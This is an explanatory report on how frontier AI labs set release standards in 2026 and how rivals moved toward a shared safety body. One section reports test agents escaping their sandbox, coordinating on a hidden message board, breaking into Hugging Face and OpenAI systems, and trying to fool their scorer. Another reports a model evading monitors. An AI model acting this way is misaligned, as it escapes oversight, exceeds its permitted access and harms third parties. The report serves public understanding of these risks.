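# Public and private safety strategies of frontier AI leaders, and how rival companies could agree on common release standards

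## Who decides when a frontier model is released, and why rivals began to discuss common rules

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The companies that build these models are called frontier developers, or informally "labs", and each decides for itself when a new model is ready for the public. A release standard is a rule stating what a company must test, show or put in place before it releases a model, and no single standard covers all the labs. In 2026 the heads of several labs began to argue that one should. By December the White House had brokered an accord, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body.

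### The companies and the people who run them

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, gives these three a clear lead and also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier developers. Elon Musk's xAI is probably one too. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from the law firm Taft, names it among five companies that had already given models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

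The American lead is clearer in some months than in others. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI and beat them on at least one independent benchmark, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would now run the laboratory, oversee Gemini and report to Pichai. Hassabis wanted time to "focus on the big picture", and still advises on models and research. So one of the most active advocates of common rules no longer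 manages, day to day, the models those rules would cover. Another DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, heads Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*.

### From a trained model to a public release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a well-documented example of the path a model takes.

A new model usually goes to work inside the company first. This is internal deployment, and it carries risks of its own, because staff may connect the model to code and networks before anyone outside has examined it. For Astra and similar models OpenAI added an alignment check that a model has to pass before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.)

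OpenAI then tests the model for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. This is its safety framework, a company's own published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also had experts assess the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then placed Astra at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there.

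That finding triggered safeguards and a delay of several weeks. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitors that can stop unauthorised activity and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. On September 1 it said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later it released the model with a system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results. The card showed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to.

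OpenAI set the threshold, organised the testing, judged the safeguards sufficient and chose the release date. Outside testers supplied evidence, but neither they nor rival companies could veto the release. The government learned of the delay because OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration", a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

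Anthropic followed much the same path with its Mythos models. It first judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release and gave access only to selected partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos but different safeguards, which pass risky questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had run internal evaluations, internal attack exercises and outside adversarial testing before the release (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

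A company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 it rolled back that commitment, Axios reported.

### Where the law comes in

Until mid-2026, US law placed almost no limits on a developer's decision to release a frontier model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get the state's approval before a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reviews the law's first year.

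On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the federal government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

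Ten days later, on June 12, the government used export controls to overrule a company anyway. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the public lost access to both models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept open the option of reimposing the controls. Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

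People disagree about what to call this arrangement. A White House official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", but unnamed people told the same outlet that the administration had begun to dictate who gets early access. The Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing, reasoning that a company that has watched a rival lose its product will not treat the next request as optional. That seems a fair reading of the incentives, though the evidence is limited to one case of compulsion and one of compliance. The more practical problem for rival companies is that they cannot plan around rules they cannot read, and as late as October the administration had not published its framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*).

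### Speaking in public and persuading in private

Company leaders who want stricter practice across the industry can push for it publicly, through essays, testimony to legislatures and published commitments, or privately, through talks with rivals and officials. Anyone can read the public statements and later hold them against the company.

Most of the leaders use both public and private strategies. Amodei is best known for his essays, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. But the same essay calls for coordination among companies, which can only come from talks with them. Hassabis published a proposal in July for an industry-funded standards body, and he had also been working on the idea privately. *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网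 (ifeng), relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that Hassabis had discussed a new safety organisation with other lab heads and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development.

The evidence is stronger for public commitments than for private talks. Anyone can check a published commitment against what the company does next, but most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from anonymous sources.

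### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind in 2026, and others in the industry cite the same ones. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their successors. On June 4 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Amodei says a drastic acceleration across the industry began around that summer.

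The worry is that capabilities can grow faster every few months if models help to build the next ones. Testing a model, understanding why it misbehaves and fixing the cause may not speed up at the same rate. A company would then know less about each new model when deciding whether to release it than it knew about the last one, with a rival close behind.

A share of code is a loose measure of this, since writing code is only part of research and people still choose most of what to try. The figures also come from the companies themselves. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also listed rapid progress in its internal research among its reasons for slowing down that August, and competitors rarely volunteer the same reason for delaying their own products.

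### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The second reason is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each model ran as an agent, meaning it could take many steps on its own towards a goal, inside an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. To measure the models' raw ability, OpenAI left off many of the safeguards that its public products have. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

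The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got around their isolation, left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and reached the internet to look for answers. On July 9, one agent took control of an application on Modal, a cloud platform. From July 10, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these events. Some press accounts listed Modal among the victims, but in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that the platform "was not compromised in any way" and that a customer had left an application exposed.

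OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary of the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). Within hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in did not improve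 their scores. Some agents noted that the activity was unethical and refused to take part.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security breach. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read more than 70,000 messages and files, and one of those agents had taken part in the hack. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR said the investigators did not think that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this.

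OpenAI is the main source on its own failings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant. OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' written reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

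### One company's problem or everyone's

The need for common rules depends partly on whether a company can fix the problem alone, and OpenAI has some evidence that it can. When it gave a model the instructions and software that surround its public products, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell more than a hundredfold. In a later simulation with bait targets, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

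Cotra thinks a company that only secures the test environment is fighting a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents this badly aligned could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. The investigation does not test this forecast. His point about other companies is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's repairs do not fix models that other companies are training.

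The repairs also took time and computing power. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that skips such measures saves both time and money. In a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each does better by defecting.

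OpenAI did slow down alone, which counts against the strongest version of that claim, but only for a matter of weeks and right after a public embarrassment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and described pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time before their next models.

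A common standard that applied only on the day of release would not have covered the main model in the July attack, because that model was never going to be released.

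## How speaking out in public is meant to change what rivals do

A company that wants its rivals to be more careful can, before any agreement exists, adopt a stricter practice, announce it publicly, and count on the other companies to feel some pressure to match it. Amodei calls this the race to the top, and it is a large part of how he defends Anthropic's existence. A company that builds a technology it considers dangerous has to explain how it makes the world safer, and Amodei's answer is that other companies adopt Anthropic's practices.

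### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes three ways that speaking out in public can change what rivals do. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. They can copy its practices to compete for staff. And the public can oversee the whole industry better if a company publishes detailed analyses of the risks.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, and becomes known for it. A candidate with several offers picks Anthropic because of X. Amodei then asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, the other companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have done this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has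 to organise it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

This works even if nobody at the rival company believes in the danger, as long as they mind losing the recruit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions competitors offering top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. The same reasoning suggests that the method should be weakest when candidates can't see a practice from outside, or when adopting it would hurt the rival more than losing recruits. It should easily get a rival to publish a safety policy, but probably not to hold back a flagship model for months.

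Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting thousands of candidates. He does not say what X was in any particular case, or which company copied it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but suspects that some candidates cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the rival to overestimate how much X matters to recruits (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

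Amodei admits a bigger problem. The method works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly for six years, at many points giving up revenue or much of its commercial lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind, so Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic has to race at all. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice, and that the best practice available is still "woefully inadequate".

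How good the bargain is depends on how much faster rivals move because Anthropic is ahead, and how much safer they become. Nobody has measured either, but there is some evidence about Anthropic's own speed. In early November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

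### June: from disclosure to binding rules

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly asked legislators to require transparency. It supported SB 53 in California and similar laws in New York and Illinois, reasoning that nobody yet knew exactly which risks to regulate and that disclosure would help people find out. Then Claude Mythos found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios's timeline of the year's warnings.

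In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the US to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block the release of any model that failed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised to support it with substantial funding. Amodei announced no new limit on Anthropic's own development.

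In the essay, Amodei also says he talks about danger so much because he considers it his duty to be open about the risks. He thinks people worry because those risks are real, and he "completely" rejects the view of some in the industry that AI needs "better marketing".

Anthropic called that month for a way to pause development, on the condition that several well-resourced labs in several countries stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argued instead that Anthropic was right to warn but had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

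### July: the employees' statement

The next push came from employees of several AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They cited as their reasons recursive self-improvement and the competitive pressure that keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is much less than asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option to pause, with a third party's support, if it became necessary.

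On the first day the list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. By early August the total had reached 1,324, as Willison (2026) noted. Some of the signatories were very senior:

- Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders
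- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
- Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic simply backed what its chief executive and co-founders had signed. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that the world might at some point have to control the speed of AI development, and that it hoped to help build the tools in an effort led by the US government. Google's official account had posted nothing about it when Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) appeared. Meta's chief scientist had signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the idea the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the greater danger.

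Amodei's theory depends on employees caring how their company behaves. If nobody at OpenAI or Google cared, managers would learn very little from losing a few recruits over a safety practice. By signing the statement, several hundred people at rival companies have now shown that they do care, most of them under their own names. Nearly half the first day's signatories already worked at Anthropic, though, so the concern had spread less widely than the list suggests. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too, which makes it easier to raise the subject at work. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government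 got involved.

Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the statement a week later but went further than its signatories by calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*).

### September: the call to slow down

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought that calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, Amodei wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company, coordinating among companies and governments in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators on its own, but it could not carry out the rest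 without rivals and governments.

Two competitors answered within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Berkowitz mentions no commitment from Musk and points out that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. A few days later Altman said in an interview that safety must determine how fast OpenAI moves, ahead of business pressure (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*).

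### November: a delay of six weeks

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part. He asked for a federal law based on five principles, one of which would make pacing mandatory. This time he also announced several steps that bound only Anthropic.

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the trained parameters someone would need to steal to copy it. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period between training any model that advances the frontier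 and using it in research on the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes both the delay and the waiting period. Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work.

A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that they wrote they had taken a similar step with OpenAI's next flagship model.

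Over six months, Amodei went from proposing rules for everyone, to opening his company to outsiders, to giving up some time. The later commitments require more of Anthropic and are easier to check.

### What rivals copied, and what else could explain it

Safety frameworks are the best older example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This order fits Amodei's account, but governments were pressing companies for such policies during the same months, so it is hard to say how much of the copying came from competition for staff. California, with Anthropic's support, has since made frameworks compulsory for large developers, so a company that publishes one today may only be obeying the law.

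Access for evaluators is the strongest evidence from 2026 that speaking out in public can change what a rival does. On September 12, Amodei made a specific promise of access, and Altman made much the same one later that day. No law required Altman's promise, and it's hard to think of another reason for its timing. Still, OpenAI had already let METR's investigators in for six days that summer, and it was under heavy public pressure over the Hugging Face attack. Altman also only promised access, which falls short of having evaluators at work inside the company.

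Altman does not seem to have needed Amodei's essay to consider slowing down in general. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on September 11, reported that he had already told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. It linked the change of tone to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security disclosures. The same day, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted AI development to slow down. OpenAI had also halted some of its training in August, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), more than three months before Anthropic announced its own delay. If either company copied the other on this point, it may well have been Anthropic.

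Amodei's essay probably did not cause OpenAI's delay, even though the two delays were announced on the same day, November 30. A company can hardly replan its next flagship model in an afternoon, so OpenAI had almost certainly made its decision before Amodei published. His essay may have persuaded Altman and Brockman to announce the delay that day.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June in response to the government, according to Nolan, because officials had decided that the model had capabilities like those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The limits resemble Anthropic's careful rollout of Mythos, so staged release is the case where a response to government is most easily mistaken for copying a rival. When OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions in September, its own framework, Anthropic's example and a recent government intervention were all reasons to do so, and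 nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

Speaking out has sometimes failed to change what rivals do. No frontier lab stopped work after Anthropic's conditional call for a pause in June, and that month's essay did not persuade Zuckerberg. In July, Anthropic was conspicuously missing from an open letter praising open AI development. Three days later it published a separate position stressing the misuse of powerful models and the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the US, which left it arguing largely on its own. The 14-day waiting period is too new to judge, but it should be a useful test of whether rivals will follow, because it takes up research time, few recruits will have heard of it, and no law requires it.

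A company's example can also lead rivals to promise less. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when a model outgrew its controls. If rivals watch what Anthropic does, any that were considering a similar promise then had one less reason to make it.

In 2026, rivals most readily copied steps that were easy, visible and specific. Shared alarm after the July attack and the threat of government action explain what they did about slowing down, a harder step, at least as much as competition for staff does.

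### Whether an interested party should set the pace

Dave Karpf objects that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was ahead in the market, had had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that every part of the plan suits Anthropic, which would like the government to require rivals to do the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent of it. He would rather see existing agencies enforce the law more strictly, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable.

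In June Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block model releases, including Anthropic's, and wrote that neither companies nor governments should have full control of AI. Karpf therefore overstates when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The two also disagree less about liability than they appear to. In November Amodei wrote that new rules should come on top of existing liability, and that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits.

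These replies don't answer the harder part of the objection. A race to the top relies on self-interest, so it doesn't require pure motives. But the leading company chooses which practices the others should match, and it will tend to choose ones it already does well.

David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, makes a simpler objection: the companies are already free to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that he is right up to a point, but so far companies have slowed down for only weeks at a time. Amodei answers that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a substantial sacrifice. Six weeks is also very little compared with the extra year or two he hopes to gain. He argued in September that a coordinated slowdown would provide more time without any company losing its commercial position.

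Others think the aim is to hold competitors back. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's September essay "makes the case to stop open source" and to concentrate power in Anthropic. According to Huxiu, critics quoted in China saw the employees' statement as an attempt by leading companies to rewrite the rules once they had started to fall behind. Amodei has written that being accused of hype, "doomerism" and capturing regulators is part of the job. He also answers that the testing he proposed in June would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which spares small firms. In the summer he wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

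That last answer is accurate but incomplete. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a dangerous release, but nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. Regulators with that power would therefore have good reason to be stricter with open-weight models from the start, whatever Amodei intends. Several of Anthropic's competitors depend on such models.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence than guesses about its motives. A draft AI bill by the company leaked in October. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). About a month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He may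 have changed his mind under criticism, or the draft may never have been his own view. He has now put the stricter position in writing, so critics can compare it with the next bill Anthropic supports.

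## How private persuasion among rivals works, and what it achieved in 2026

For months before publishing a plan in July 2026, Demis Hassabis talked privately to the heads of rival labs and to the Trump administration. That gave critics much less to check than Amodei's essays, which they can compare with what Anthropic does afterwards.

A company that sets an example hopes rivals will follow later. In private talks, the persuader tries to get several companies to act at the same time, which matters most for steps no company wants to take first, such as holding back a finished model.

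### Quiet attempts before 2026

Hassabis had tried quiet arrangements before, and they mostly went badly. Sebastian Mallaby describes several in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis. In DeepMind's early years, Hassabis hoped to keep powerful AI safe by getting the best developers onto a single team, an idea sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. According to Mallaby, as quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, listened to the company's plans, and then used what they had heard "to double-cross him" when OpenAI was founded. This is Hassabis's side of the story. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and did not want Google to control it.

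Hassabis next spent more than two years negotiating with his own employer to make DeepMind semi-independent within Alphabet, with its own oversight board. He also had a $1 billion plan to leave. Sundar Pichai refused because he considered AI too central to Google's core business to spin out, according to The Times of India's *When Sundar Pichai made it clear to Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis had little bargaining power because Google already owned DeepMind.

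Until late 2022 the labs also seem to have shared an unwritten habit of caution about releasing new models. According to the same *Book review*, OpenAI broke with it by rushing out ChatGPT after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". This is probably the best historical argument for a private channel, because an honest phone call might have corrected the rumour. It also shows that an unwritten understanding does little to restrain a company that suspects another of breaking it.

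Hassabis refused to sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would have stopped, with nobody to monitor them. But he saw some hope in AI having only a few leading actors, who all knew each other. By February 2025 he sounded gloomier. At a summit in Paris, where the US and Britain declined to sign a joint text on AI safety, he told Axios (2025) that agreeing on common rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do", and pointed to the lack of cooperation on climate.

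### Early summer: Hassabis talks to rivals and officials

By the summer of 2026 Hassabis had a better argument to make in these conversations. The government had frozen Anthropic's newest models in June without a settled procedure, and it could do the same to any lab. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

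The same interview is the best on-record evidence of the private effort. Axios reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He confirmed the talks with the administration, saying "the noises I've been hearing are very positive", so he was lobbying officials before he published. He also said that the other major lab leaders agreed with him at a high level, but at that point this was only his own description of their views.

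The details come from unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by 凤凰网. They date the conversations with Bessent to early summer and name a second official, Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's senior technology advisers. The talks with other lab heads took place in the weeks before Hassabis gave up running DeepMind. Hassabis did not respond to the newspaper's questions. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis was uniquely placed to help make advanced models safe, without confirming or denying the meetings.

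The lab heads had chances to talk. On June 17, five days after the government restricted Anthropic's models, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all attended a meeting with G7 leaders, according to a CNBC report copied by The Greek Courier (2026). Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were there too. But about a dozen technology executives took part, and nobody has reported that the three lab heads discussed a standards body there.

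According to the *Journal*'s sources, Hassabis told his peers that the proposed organisation was comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In public he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The two are quite different, since governments set up the nuclear agency and the brokerage industry pays for FINRA. He may simply have liked both comparisons, but the one to FINRA was much easier to offer an administration that said it did not want to license AI. Private talks can show which version of an idea an official would accept.

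### July: the plan becomes public

On July 14 Hassabis published his proposal for a US-led, industry-funded body that would test frontier models before release. Rivals replied publicly within a week. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Altman called it "thoughtful" and that Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and so did Mustafa Suleyman. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a licence, saw merit in it.

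Such quick and friendly replies are consistent with the account of months of preparation, but they are weak evidence for it because a company can offer praise without committing to anything. Kahn mentions no company that responded by promising to submit a model.

Kahn also relays a Bloomberg report, again based on unnamed sources, that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. If so, it is unclear who was persuading whom. Hassabis may have brought the idea to Bessent, or the two may have worked it out together. Officials also had their own reasons to want a plan. After intervening twice that summer, they privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

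Hassabis was well placed to make the request. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) contrasted him with Altman, whom people had painted as a mercenary, and Amodei, whom critics accused of spreading fear. But Hassabis also had a stake in the outcome. When he stepped aside in August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that is behind gives up less when everyone has to wait for tests, and Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the proposal "self-serving". Amodei faces the same suspicion, but because Anthropic was ahead.

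### September: three companies, one plan

On September 13, a day after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had been discussing a joint body before the essay appeared.

Two days later OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave the confirmation, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). This is the best-established fact about the talks, but it does not settle when they began or who asked for what.

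The following details also come from anonymous accounts. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted the government involved, but a draft executive order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement among themselves before it would do more, according to 李's summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

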